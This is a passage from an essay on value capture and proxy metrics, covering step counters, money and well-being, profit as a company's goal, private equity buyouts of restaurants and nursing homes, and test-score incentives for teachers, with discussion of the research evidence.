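His second complaint is that people who adopt a ready-made value stop working out their own. Nguyen follows the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks we learn what to value by trying out goals and noticing how our lives go when we pursue them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to climb harder and harder routes on the standard difficulty scale, as most beginners do. It made him miserable. He then began looking for elegant routes and climbing them with as much control as he could, and he came home from trips happy. Someone captured by the difficulty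 scale would have ignored the misery or taken it as a reason to train harder.

Nguyen's argument for the second complaint is mainly about results rather than freedom. He says he is undecided on whether shaping one's own values is good in itself, partly because everyone first gets values from parents, friends and culture. Consent doesn't remove the problem. People who buy a step counter often want it to change their motives, but they can't change how it counts. Nguyen compares this to a phone's licence agreement, which people can only accept or reject as a whole.

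The evidence for this harm is thinner than the evidence that capture happens. The sociologists show that rankings changed what applicants talked about, but they don't show that the applicants' lives went worse. Nguyen relies mostly on Millgram's theory and his own experience to argue that capture does this harm. He also admits that some climbers flourish by moving up the difficulty scale. A standard goal can suit a person by luck, and finding a better one takes time and effort that not everyone wants to spend on a hobby.

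### Keeping a proxy under control

Nguyen doesn't think value capture is always wrong, and his definition excludes proxies that people keep under reflective control. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy after years at a desk can't easily aim at that every day, so they might count steps, which is a simpler target. After a few months, they can ask whether walking more has made their body feel better. As long as they keep, change or drop the target based on the answer, this isn't value capture.

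But people can lose that control without noticing. Nguyen has heard many people say they bought a Fitbit for their health or happiness and realised years later that they had forgotten both. A useful test might be to ask when they last gave up steps for something better. John and Shelley would have failed this test on most evenings of the holiday.

Ridge (2021), responding to Nguyen's earlier work on games, argues in *The Value of Value Capture* that people should sometimes let a crude value take over. His main example is a drinker at high risk of alcoholism. Ideally, this person would have an occasional glass of wine. But each glass seems to carry so little risk that it is always worth having, and enough glasses could ruin the person's life. The drinker may do better to believe "I should never drink", even though it is false.

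An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose n drinks a week give n units of enjoyment, and the expected harm from alcoholism is n²/5. Two drinks are then worth 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, about as good as this person can do, while ten are worth 10 − 20 = −10. If the drinker considers each glass as though it were the only one that week, each seems worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the drinker keeps saying yes and may well end up at ten. A rule of never drinking is worth 0, which is worse than two drinks a week but much better than ten.

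The argument works only if the harm builds up in this way or the drinker cares too little about the future. If every drink were worth its risk no matter how many others the person had, all of them together would be worth their combined risk, and the rule would have no problem to solve.

Ridge concludes that "wrong values" can mean values that are inaccurate or values that make a person's life go worse. These usually go together, but the drinker's rule is inaccurate and makes life go better, much like Dworkin's false targets. Ridge thinks apps can help people hold on to such rules. One such app, Nomo, counts the time since a user's last drink to the minute and awards a chip at each milestone.

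Nguyen's exception covers part of this case. People can keep reflective control without reconsidering a rule every time someone offers them a drink. They could review it once a year with a doctor, just as the Fitbit user waits a few months. But Ridge's drinker has to believe something false, and an honest review might destroy the belief along with its benefits, which is a real drawback of reflection. His example is also unusually safe, because someone who has stopped drinking can't take the rule any further, whereas someone who wants more steps or more money can always sacrifice something else to get them.

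### Games, jobs and the power to quit

In *The Score*, published in January 2026, Nguyen asks why people enjoy scores in games but often find them deadening elsewhere. A game also gives its players a goal, but they adopt it for an evening, usually for the sake of the struggle or the company, and can drop it when they like. Rothfeld's very favourable review, *A Philosopher's Case for Living Playfully Without Keeping Score* (2026), adds another part of Nguyen's explanation. Designers tune a game's score to make playing satisfying, whereas institutions want scores they can use in many settings.

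Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, thinks the comparison is confused. The score is part of a board game, and there would be no game without it. Nobody needs a list of countries' national incomes or a week's cinema takings to live their lives, and such a list becomes a scoring system only when people treat it as one. Martin thinks people should realise that they can often ignore it. This is a fair correction to how Nguyen describes metrics, but it leaves his problem largely unsolved, because value capture is what happens when people treat a number as a score. Martin also concedes that people can't always ignore such numbers. His son's grades will affect which colleges accept him, whatever Martin thinks of grades.

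Recht (2026), in *Only One Company Makes the Game Monopoly*, thinks Nguyen underrates power and prefers an explanation by the anthropologist David Graeber. Graeber held that games and bureaucracies both promise clear rules that treat everyone alike. The main difference, for him, is that bureaucracies ultimately back their rules with force. People with power don't have to understand those below them, who have to keep guessing what the powerful will do. This explains why a tax office can be frightening when a complicated board game isn't, but it doesn't explain the case of John and Shelley, since nobody was forcing them to walk.

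People can therefore be stuck with a number because they have come to love it or because somebody else controls what happens if they ignore it. Reflection helps with the first problem but does little for the second. Nguyen seems to agree. As 99% Invisible summarises his view, people who quit a game lose nothing, but people who ignore their targets at work may lose their jobs. He suggests keeping some distance from the number. A writer may need subscribers to reach people, for example, but can still be willing to lose some to write something better. When asked how to stop playing somebody else's game altogether, he admits, in a passage Martin quotes, that he has no great answer.

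In an interview with Nguyen, summarised by a reader in *Metrics*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk raised a different worry, that without metrics people often can't tell whether their work is achieving anything. This is a good reason to collect numbers. A step counter, for example, may show someone who feels active that they walk only 2,000 steps a day. Nguyen has no objection to using one for information, but he does object when people also let the count determine why they walk.

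### What having money does

Money combines both problems, because hardly anyone can stop needing it and it gives people an exact measure of how well they are doing. Researchers have tested whether it is a good proxy for a good life by asking whether richer people are happier. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day feelings improved with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that these feelings kept improving well beyond that. The two sides then reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party.

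In *Income and Emotional Well-being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers used Killingsworth's sample of 33,391 employed adults in the United States, who had answered questions on their phones at random moments of the day. The main question was "How do you feel right now?", answered on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. For most people, each doubling of household income went with about the same gain in happiness. Among roughly the least happy fifth at each income, happiness rose with income until about $100,000 and then levelled off. Among the happiest 30%, it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

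This explains the earlier disagreement. Kahneman and Deaton had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, and most people's answers were already so positive that they could hardly improve. Their questions distinguished degrees of unhappiness much better than degrees of happiness, so the plateau they found was mainly among unhappy people.

Overall, income and happiness were only weakly correlated, at about 0.09. Typical happiness differed by only about 5 points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. That range covers about four doublings of income, so each doubling goes with a little over 1 point. An extra $10,000 would correspond to about 0.7 points for a household on $20,000, but less than 0.1 for one on $200,000. Income is thus a proxy that keeps rising with happiness, but each extra dollar goes with a smaller gain. Giving up something income doesn't measure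 in order to earn more is therefore a worse trade the richer someone already is.

These figures compare different people, and happier people may also find it easier to earn more. Lotteries are better evidence of what money itself does. *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the difference showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

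A large American experiment was less encouraging. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payments reduced stress at first, but the improvement didn't last. More money probably makes people's lives somewhat better, but much more reliably in their own overall judgement than in how they feel from day to day.

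### What aiming at money does

None of these studies measures how much people care about money. *A Meta-analysis of the Dark Side of the American Dream* (Bradshaw et al., 2023) combined 105 studies of people's goals, with about 70,000 participants. It compared extrinsic goals, such as wealth, fame and good looks, with intrinsic ones, such as close relationships, personal growth and helping others. Wanting extrinsic goals had no clear relation to well-being on its own, but people who ranked them above intrinsic goals tended to have lower well-being, with a correlation of about −0.2.

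So the trouble seems to come from prioritising money and status, while wanting them alongside other things looks fairly harmless. But a correlation of −0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people, and wealth was just one of the goals in the comparison. An earlier meta-analysis by Dittmar, Bond and colleagues (2014), *The Relationship Between Materialism and Personal Well-being*, separated measures of how much people emphasise money from broader measures of materialism, which include judging success by possessions. The correlation with well-being was only about −0.1 for money alone, compared with −0.19 for the broader measures.

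The direction of cause is also uncertain here, since unhappy or insecure people may turn to money for comfort. Kasser and colleagues tested this in *Changes in Materialism, Changes in Well-being* (2014) by randomly assigning some American adolescents to a programme that encouraged them to save and share their money as well as spend it. Among those who had been very materialistic at the start, self-esteem rose over the following months compared with similar adolescents who hadn't taken part. This suggests that priorities do have some effect on well-being, though the experiment had only about 70 participants.

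Having money can also make a person more satisfied with life while aiming at it makes the same person less satisfied. Nickerson and colleagues (2003), in *Zeroing in on the Dark Side of the American Dream*, followed more than 12,000 people who had said, when they entered selective American colleges in 1976, how important it was to them to be very well off. About twenty years later, those who had cared most about it tended to be less satisfied with their lives, but this difference shrank as household income rose, so getting the money seems to have offset some of the harm of wanting it. But the more important financial success had been to them as students, the less satisfied they were with their family lives, whatever they now earned.

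## Profit as the single goal of a company

People who rank money above everything else tend to be less satisfied with their lives, but a company has no friendships or family life to neglect. Perhaps it can safely pursue only profit, and leave its owners, workers and customers to spend the money on whatever they care about. Economists who defend this view usually see profit as a means to other things people value. They make the strong claim that people get more of those things if every company pursues profit than if managers weigh them all case by case.

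The best-known defence of profit as a company's single goal is Milton Friedman's *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970). Friedman argued that an executive works for the company's owners and should run it as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible while obeying the law and ethical custom. He argued that an executive who spends the company's money on a good cause is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to spend the tax, although nobody elected him.

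This argument is mainly about who owns the money. It doesn't show that the public gains when companies pursue profit. If the owners wanted something other than money, then by the same reasoning the executive should provide that instead.

### One objective or several

Michael Jensen, who taught at Harvard Business School, tried to show that the public does gain. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, calls his work on conflicts between managers and owners the cornerstone of modern corporate finance. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), Jensen argues that a company needs a single objective, and that this should be its total market value.

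Suppose a board tells a manager to maximise both profit and market share. Cutting prices would raise the company's share from 20% to 30% and its profit from $50 million to $60 million, so the cut would serve both goals. Cutting them again would raise the share to 40% but reduce profit to $45 million. The manager can't maximise both, and the board hasn't said how much profit a point of market share is worth. Jensen concludes that a manager with several things to maximise has no objective.

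That goes a little too far, since the manager at least knows to make the first cut. The board could also settle the matter by valuing each point of market share at $2 million. The second cut would then be worth making, because the company would give up $15 million of profit for market share valued at $20 million. Jensen could reply that the board now has a single objective again. But that objective is no longer simply money. His argument therefore shows that managers need some way to make trade-offs, but not what they should be trading off.

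Jensen's point about accountability is stronger. Suppose a chief executive loses $30 million by keeping an old factory open. If her only job was to increase the company's value, the board can ask why she failed. If she was also supposed to look after the workers, the suppliers, the town and the environment, she can answer that the workers did well. If she had closed the factory, she could have pointed to the profit instead. Jensen thought this was one reason managers liked stakeholder theory, the view that a company should serve everyone with a stake in it. He also criticised the "balanced scorecard", a long list of performance measures that managers were supposed to improve together, because it didn't combine them into a single score.

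### Why market value?

Jensen's reason for choosing market value, much like Posner's defence of wealth, starts from voluntary trade. Suppose a bakery spends $3 on flour, labour and rent to make a loaf, and sells it for $5. If everyone involved could have refused, the $2 profit is a sign that the bakery turned what it bought into something people value more.

Total market value is the value of all financial claims on a company, including its debts as well as its shares. The debts matter because shareholders can gain at the lenders' expense. Suppose a company has $100 million in cash and owes $100 million, so its shares are worth nothing. It can bet the cash on a project that returns either $180 million or nothing, with equal chances. The shareholders would keep $80 million if the project succeeded, so the bet is worth $40 million to them. But the lenders' expected repayment falls from $100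 million to $50 million, so total market value falls from $100 million to $90 million. A manager who maximised the value of the shares would take the bet, while one who maximised total market value, as Jensen recommends, would refuse it.

Market value also includes future profits. If a company saves $1 million this year by cancelling staff training but loses $300,000 every year after that, the later losses are worth about $3 million today at an interest rate of 10%. Cancelling the training therefore reduces the company's value by about $2 million. Jensen thought managers could not maximise long-run value while mistreating their workers or customers, and he called this view enlightened value maximisation.

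He also warned managers not to chase today's share price, because investors may not know what managers know. This is sensible advice, but it weakens the argument about accountability. A manager whose company's share price has fallen can say that investors don't understand the long-term plan, and the board has to judge whether that is true.

### When profit and welfare separate

Jensen held that if all companies maximise their total value, they maximise social welfare, provided there are no monopolies and nobody is harmed without compensation. He left it to governments to make rules where these conditions fail. The bakery example also depends on customers knowing what they are buying. Friedman's doctrine included a similar condition. In a 1962 passage quoted by Elrick and Thies, he required "open and free competition without deception or fraud".

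**Monopoly.** A monopolist's high price lowers wealth by turning customers away, as with the $50 medicine, but it can still raise profit. Suppose a town's only bus company can provide each ride for $2. A hundred passengers would pay up to $8 and another hundred would pay up to $4. If the company charges everyone $4, its profit is $400. If it charges $8, half the passengers stay at home and $200 of wealth is lost, but its profit rises to $600. The company could not keep the higher price if it had a competitor.

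**Uncompensated harm.** *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) describes a company that can make $150 of profit while causing $60 of pollution damage, or $100 without polluting. Clean production is better by $10 overall, but dirty production is more profitable. If the company had to pay for the damage, dirty production would earn it only $90, so it would choose clean production.

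**Uninformed customers.** Suppose a manufacturer of children's car seats can save $5 a seat by using a weaker buckle. The seat is then worth $40 less to parents, but they can't see the difference, so they keep paying the same price. Profit rises by $5 a seat while wealth falls by $35. The weaker buckle might hurt the manufacturer's reputation, but only if enough parents find out, and most of them will never have a crash.

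Something similar happens if the people who use a product don't pay for it. An insurer that pays a clinic the same fee for good and bad treatment gives the clinic no reason to spend more on treatment, unless patients would otherwise go elsewhere.

Under Jensen's conditions, prices make a company take account of goods it doesn't care about. When a condition fails, the bus rides, the clean river and the strong buckle become uncounted goods, like beauty in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. But even when all the conditions hold, "social welfare" here means total wealth, and a dollar counts the same whoever gets it. Anyone who rejected that assumption in Posner's case has the same reason to reject it here.

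### What shareholders want

Hart and Zingales accept Friedman's premise that, in many public companies, managers should do what the shareholders want, but they deny that shareholders want only money. Many shareholders also buy electric cars or free-range chicken, although cheaper products would suit them just as well. Someone who would spend $100 of their own money to prevent $120 of pollution would presumably want their company to do the same. They conclude that companies should maximise shareholder welfare, which includes these other concerns.

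Friedman's followers can reply that the company should make the money and let shareholders spend it on the causes they choose. This works well for charity, because a shareholder can give away a dollar as easily as the company can. It works less well when Walmart sells high-capacity magazines, which some killers have used in mass shootings. Shareholders worried about these shootings could spend their dividends on campaigns for gun control, but it may be much more effective for Walmart not to sell the magazines.

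The reply succeeds for the polluting company if cleaning up the river costs less than the $50 in profit that shareholders would lose by avoiding the pollution. If the clean-up costs $30, they should let the company pollute, take the $150 profit and pay for the clean-up, which leaves them with $120 and a clean river. Maximising market value then serves them well, provided they actually pay for the clean-up. But if it costs $80, having the company avoid the pollution is cheaper. Maximising market value therefore fails to maximise shareholder welfare when a harm costs more to undo than to avoid and shareholders care enough about the harm to give up the profit.

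Hart and Zingales also work out how much they have to care. If λ is the weight a shareholder gives to a dollar of harm to other people, compared with a dollar of the company's profit, the shareholder will vote for clean production when

λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) / damage.

In the example this is 50/60, so the shareholder must care about other people's losses at least five-sixths as much as about profit. Perhaps few shareholders are that generous. If the pollution did $500 of damage, caring just over one-tenth as much would be enough.

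Shareholder welfare is still a proxy for everyone's welfare. The people living by the river have no vote unless they own shares. If the shareholders don't care about them, the company will pollute as before. One company's restraint may also achieve little if its customers go to a competitor. Hart and Zingales raise this problem but don't solve it.

Hart and Zingales also explain why companies might pursue money even when most of their shareholders would rather they didn't. Suppose a company is worth $100 if it is clean and $150 if it pollutes. A bidder who plans to pollute offers $120 for the clean company, and says that anyone who refuses to sell will get only $110 if the takeover succeeds. No small shareholder can stop the takeover alone, so each does better by selling, even if most of them would have voted against it. Nobody has the same incentive to buy a dirty company and clean it up,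 because they would pay $150 for a company that would then be worth $100. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift".

They acknowledge that changes in American law have made takeovers like this much harder. But they think the drift may continue because directors and fund managers wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximise financial returns. Martin Shkreli, for example, cited such a duty when people criticised his company for raising the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold.

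Hart and Zingales propose letting shareholders vote on the main questions of policy. This answers much of Jensen's objection to multiple goals. If shareholders vote that the company should stop selling high-capacity magazines, managers can maximise profit from everything else, and anyone can check whether the magazines are still on sale. It would be much harder to check whether managers had obeyed an instruction to treat workers with dignity. Hart and Zingales concede that voting can fail to combine very different preferences sensibly, and that market value might then be the best available goal. In *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), they describe a dramatic increase in shareholder pressure over environmental and social issues, some of it for policies that may reduce market value.

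### Restaurants after a buyout

Private equity buyouts offer some evidence of what happens when owners push harder for profit. A private equity firm buys a company mostly with borrowed money, which the company then owes, and usually tries to resell it within three to seven years. The people who run the fund typically keep 20% of the gains. Jensen argued in 1989 that these arrangements improve how companies are managed, because the debt disciplines managers and the owners watch the company closely.

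Bernstein and Sheen (2014), in *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts*, tested this using the results of every surprise restaurant health inspection in Florida from 2002 to 2012. During that time private equity firms bought 94 chains, with about 3,700 restaurants in the state. After a buyout, critical violations, such as food kept at unsafe temperatures, fell by about 0.66 per inspection, or roughly 15%. The number of less serious violations didn't change.

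Private equity firms might have bought chains that were about to improve anyway. To check, Bernstein and Sheen compared restaurants that a chain owned with others that independent franchisees ran under the same name. Customers can hardly tell the two apart, but the chain's new owners have much less power over franchisees. Most of the improvement was in the restaurants that the chains owned, which suggests that the new owners caused it. Staff numbers fell slightly, so the restaurants did not improve by hiring more people. Menu prices also fell compared with those of competitors.

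In a summary of the later, published version, Bernstein (2016) reports a larger reduction in violations, 25% after four years compared with competing restaurants nearby. The improvement was greater when the private equity partners had experience running businesses, especially restaurants. So the owners' expertise seems to have mattered as well as their desire for profit.

### Nursing homes after a buyout

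The results for American nursing homes were much worse. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,674 homes that private equity firms acquired in 128 deals with other for-profit homes. The sample contained 4.2 million patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people. About one in six of these patients died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving.

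A simple comparison before and after the buyouts shows deaths rising by only 2%, but the homes also began to admit healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared patients by how much further they lived from the nearest private equity home than from the nearest other home. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, so those who lived relatively close to a private equity home were more likely to go there, but they were otherwise very similar to the rest. Any difference in their death rates is therefore likely to come from the homes.

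By this method, going to a nursing home owned by private equity raised a patient's chance of dying by about 2 percentage points, a relative increase of 11%. Gupta and colleagues estimate that this caused about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years. Their method accounts better for differences between patients than for differences between homes, since private equity firms may have bought homes that were unusually easy to make worse. However, the homes they bought had not been getting worse before the purchase.

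The homes cut the hours per patient of frontline nursing staff, who wash patients and help them move, by about 3%. They increased the hours of registered nurses, the most highly trained group, by about 10%. Regulators watch registered nurse staffing closely, and a home needs registered nurses to qualify for Medicare payments, so the owners seem to have protected the kind of care that the payer checks. Using earlier research on staffing, Gupta and colleagues calculate that the loss of frontline hours would raise the death rate by about 0.25 percentage points. That is about an eighth of the increase they found, so most of the effect must have other causes.

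Longer stays may be one of them. Medicare pays the full cost of only the first 20 days, and private equity homes lengthened stays that would otherwise have been very short. The homes also took on much more debt, and their interest payments more than tripled.

Some of the damage may come from maximising the fund's returns rather than the company's total value. In 2007 the Carlyle Group bought the nursing home chain HCR ManorCare for about $6.3 billion, borrowing roughly three-quarters of the price. Four years later it sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion, which gave investors a substantial return but left the chain paying rent on homes it had owned. The chain eventually couldn't meet its payments and entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018. Jensen's objective includes lenders' losses, so it doesn't commit him to defending a deal that enriched the fund at their expense.

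### What customers can observe and who pays

The most natural explanation for the contrast is that restaurants lose money when they get worse and nursing homes mostly don't. Diners pay for their own meals and can go somewhere else next time. They can't see how cold the fridge is, but they seem to notice some difference, since Bernstein and Sheen found that chains with more critical violations had worse Yelp reviews. Restaurants with more violations were also more likely to close, and inspectors can fine them or shut them down.

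Many nursing home patients are ill or confused and choose a home by distance. The government provides about 75% of an average home's revenue, at a daily rate that doesn't depend on the quality of care. It also publishes star ratings, but earlier research found that patients respond to them weakly or not at all. Gupta and colleagues found that ratings fell after buyouts only in homes that got an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare, which fits this explanation. But they found no such difference in the other outcomes they checked, and homes that rely more on Medicare may differ in other ways.

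Comparing two industries can't establish the explanation, because restaurants and nursing homes also differ in their regulation, their debts and the skills their work requires, and the studies measure very different things. A drop in violations at restaurants doesn't show that the workers were better off or that the chains were financially sound. Fortune (2025) reports that 21 American restaurant or bar chains filed for bankruptcy in 2024, and that 10 of them, including Red Lobster and TGI Fridays, had private equity backing. It is hard to tell whether 10 is disproportionate without knowing what share of all chains had such backing.

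A better test would keep the industry the same and change how easily customers can go elsewhere. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta (2025) come close to this in *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition*, a study of nursing homes published in *Management Science* in April 2026. They find that private equity homes responded more strongly than others to local competition, even when they compare only homes bought in the same deal. Private equity homes also responded more to a policy that helped people compare nursing homes. In an earlier version of the study, according to UCLA Anderson Review, private equity ownership reduced spending on staff by 4.3% in less competitive markets. Gupta and colleagues report that, in the same research, nursing staff increased after buyouts in competitive markets and decreased in concentrated ones.

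This is good evidence that the effect of pursuing profit depends on whether customers have alternatives and can compare them. It also makes it harder to blame private equity owners as such, since the same owners behaved differently in different places. But none of these studies tested a change in who pays for care, so the evidence that government payment contributes to the harm still comes mainly from comparing homes that rely more on Medicare with those that rely less on it.

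## Test scores as the goal of schools

Governments pay for state schools but have trouble checking much of the teaching. These schools have no profits to judge them by, so officials who want to reward good teaching have often used test scores. Tests measure some of what people want from a school, such as reading and arithmetic, but they are much worse at measuring curiosity, creative thinking or clear speech.

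### Two tasks, one of them measured

Around 1990 Americans were arguing about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect whatever the tests left out. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model in which the opponents can be right even if the tests are accurate and teachers respond strongly to money. Economists had mostly treated incentive pay as a way to make people work harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom added that when a job has several parts, incentive pay also changes how people divide their attention among them.

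Suppose a teacher divides the week between basic skills, which are on the state test, and higher-order thinking, which isn't. An hour of one is as tiring as an hour of the other. The teacher likes the job enough to work 40 hours without a bonus, and will divide those hours however the school asks. If learning in each area is the square root of the hours spent on it, spending 20 hours on each produces 4.47 units of each, or 8.94 in total.

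The school now adds a bonus for test scores, and the teacher works 50 hours. Time spent on basic skills earns the bonus but time spent on higher-order thinking doesn't, so the teacher spends all 50 hours on basic skills. Tested learning rises from 4.47 to 7.07, but total learning falls from 8.94 to 7.07. The teacher would divide the time the same way for a smaller bonus. The teacher will work on both tasks only if both pay the same, and since the school can't measure higher-order thinking, the only rate it can pay for both is zero.

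A flat wage works well here because the teacher already works hard without a bonus. If the teacher worked only 10 hours for a flat wage and split them evenly, total learning would be 4.47 units. A bonus that raised this to 30 hours, all on basic skills, would produce 5.48 units. With these numbers, a bonus increases total learning whenever it more than doubles the hours, although the school should also consider the burden of the extra work on the teacher.

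Few real teachers would abandon an untested subject completely, and Holmstrom and Milgrom have a more general formula for those who shift only part of their effort. If the test is accurate, the best bonus for an extra hour on the tested task is

bonus = value of the hour − (hours withdrawn from the untested task × value of each of those hours).

Suppose an hour on either task is worth $20, and teachers spend half an hour less on the untested task for each extra hour they spend on the tested one. The best bonus is $20 − $10 = $10. If they spend a full hour less, the best bonus is zero. If they spend half an hour less but an hour on the untested task is worth $50, the best bonus is $20 − $25 = −$5, so the school should in theory pay teachers less when scores rise. Teachers could easily lower their pupils' scores to collect the extra pay, so in practice the school would do best to offer no bonus.

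The two tasks can also help each other. Suppose time spent on reading makes history easier to teach, so teachers who add an hour of reading also choose to add half an hour of history. The best bonus is now $20 + $10 = $30, which is more than the reading hour alone is worth, because the bonus also increases the untested work. The school can then reward scores without harming the rest of its teaching.

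Schools can sometimes avoid the conflict by separating the tasks. One teacher could teach basic skills for a bonus while another taught essay writing for a flat wage, and neither would have a reason to neglect one subject for the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that employers should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. But a village school with three teachers, each responsible for every subject in one or more grades, would find this hard to do.

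### Prizes in Kenya

Experiments can test whether the tasks compete or help each other. In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 primary schools in western Kenya, chosen at random from 100 that the Ministry of Education considered particularly in need of help. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) compared these schools with the other 50. The prizes, such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, were worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary. They went to teachers of grades 4 to 8 in the schools with the highest or most improved average scores on the district's exams, and 24 of the 50 schools won a prize.

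The charity didn't want schools to raise their averages by keeping weak pupils away from the exam. It therefore gave absent pupils 15 out of 100 in most subjects, less than they could expect from guessing, and zero in English.

In the second year, the prize schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the formula that decided the prizes. (A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile.) Most of this gain came from persuading more pupils to take the exam. Absent pupils counted as about 13 points on average, while those who took the exam averaged 38, so each additional pupil who took it added about 25 points, or two standard deviations. The share of pupils taking it rose by 7 percentage points, which added about 0.14 standard deviations to the average, while better scores among those who took it added only about 0.08.

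The charity also set its own exam, which did not count towards the prizes. In the second year most of its questions asked pupils to fill in a blank, whereas the district's exams were almost all multiple choice. Pupils in the prize schools scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher on the district exams but no higher on the charity's. This may mean that they had learned little beyond how to take the district exams, but both estimates are imprecise, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

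Other results support the same interpretation. Teachers in the area were absent about a fifth of the time, and the prizes didn't improve their attendance. Teachers in the prize schools assigned no more homework, and no fewer pupils dropped out, but headmasters reported more exam preparation sessions. On the charity's English exam, pupils in the prize schools did relatively better on the harder multiple-choice questions than on the fill-in-the-blank ones. The year after the prizes ended, the prize schools no longer did better on the formula.

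Glewwe and colleagues' results suggest that teachers found easy ways to win the prizes, but not that they gave up anything else to do so. None of the broader outcomes got significantly worse. The prizes may even have helped poorer pupils compete for places in secondary school, since richer families could already get this kind of coaching.

### Bonuses in India

A larger experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had much better results. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) randomly divided 300 rural government schools into three groups of 100. In one group, teachers earned bonuses for their own pupils' improvement in maths and language. In another, every teacher in a school earned the same bonus, based on the school's average improvement. The third group had no bonuses. The bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement, though in the first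 year only improvement beyond five points counted. Bonuses were meant to average about 3% of a teacher's annual salary.

After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were 0.27 standard deviations ahead in maths and 0.17 ahead in language. They were also 0.11 ahead in science and 0.18 ahead in social studies, although teachers earned no bonus for those subjects. Progress in maths and language accounted for nearly all of the gains in science and social studies. Pupils who read better can learn more from a science book, so their scores in these subjects could improve even if the teaching stayed the same.

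Teaching to the test could still explain some of the gains. When asked how they had prepared for the tests, 30% of teachers in the bonus schools mentioned practice tests, compared with 14% elsewhere. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that pupils may have picked up exam techniques that also worked in science and social studies. But exam technique is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because the bonus schools were ahead by similar amounts on multiple-choice questions and those that required a written answer. They also did better on questions that tested familiar skills in an unfamiliar way.

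Muralidharan and Sundararaman give two reasons why bonuses may work better in India than the multitask model might suggest. First, many teachers there do little without them. An earlier survey found a quarter of Indian teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching. The bonuses didn't improve attendance, but they seem to have led teachers to do more when present, including extra classes outside school hours. Second, Indian schools already concentrate on exams, so preparing pupils for a test may not differ much from what teachers there consider good teaching.

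These reasons can't fully explain the contrast with Kenya, where teachers were also often absent and exams also mattered a lot. The design of the rewards may have made a difference. Kenyan schools competed for a fixed number of prizes, so a small improvement might earn nothing, while Indian teachers knew what each point was worth. In India, individual bonuses also produced a gain of 0.28 after two years, compared with 0.15 for shared bonuses, and Kenya had only shared prizes. But the experiments also measured learning differently, and nobody has tested one country's scheme in the other.

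Bonuses for teachers can also fail to raise scores. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite experiments in New York and Tennessee that found no effect on pupils' learning. In Andhra Pradesh, however, bonuses improved learning more than spending a similar amount on an extra teacher or on materials, which raised scores by only about 0.09 standard deviations.

### Similar skills on another test

If pupils are learning more, their scores should also rise on other tests of the same skills. In the 1990s Texas reported large gains on its state test, the TAAS, and people called them the "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to graduate, and officials used the scores in judging teachers and principals. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared the state's TAAS results with its results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which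 tests a sample of American pupils. NAEP scores have no consequences for pupils or teachers. Pupils may therefore try less hard on the NAEP, but this should lower scores about equally every year and so have little effect on the trend.

Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state's TAAS test, depending on the pupils' ethnic group, but on the national NAEP test they rose by only 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for others. On the TAAS, Black and Hispanic pupils also appeared to be catching up with white pupils, while on NAEP the two groups' gains were almost equal. An official who relied on the TAAS would have misjudged both how much pupils had improved and who had improved most.

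But part of the improvement was real. Fourth graders in Texas gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations in maths on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, substantially more than pupils nationally. Their gains on the TAAS were larger. Some of the difference may also be harmless, since teachers ought to concentrate on their own state's curriculum, which may not match what NAEP covers.

A much broader comparison suggests that the gap still exists but is smaller. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) matched 628 two-year changes in state test scores between 2009 and 2024 with changes on NAEP for the same state, subject and grade, leaving out the change from 2019 to 2022 because of the pandemic. On average, the state tests showed about 0.05 standard deviations more progress every two years than NAEP. From 2015 onwards, state scores rose by about 0.03 standard deviations on average every two years,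 while NAEP scores fell by about 0.02.

A gap of 0.05 standard deviations is small, but it can accumulate. If a state kept the same test for ten years and the gap grew by that much every two years, the state would report a quarter of a standard deviation more progress than NAEP. In practice, states often replace their tests and have to start a new series of results. The figures don't show how much of the gap comes from coaching and cheating and how much comes from real learning that NAEP doesn't cover.

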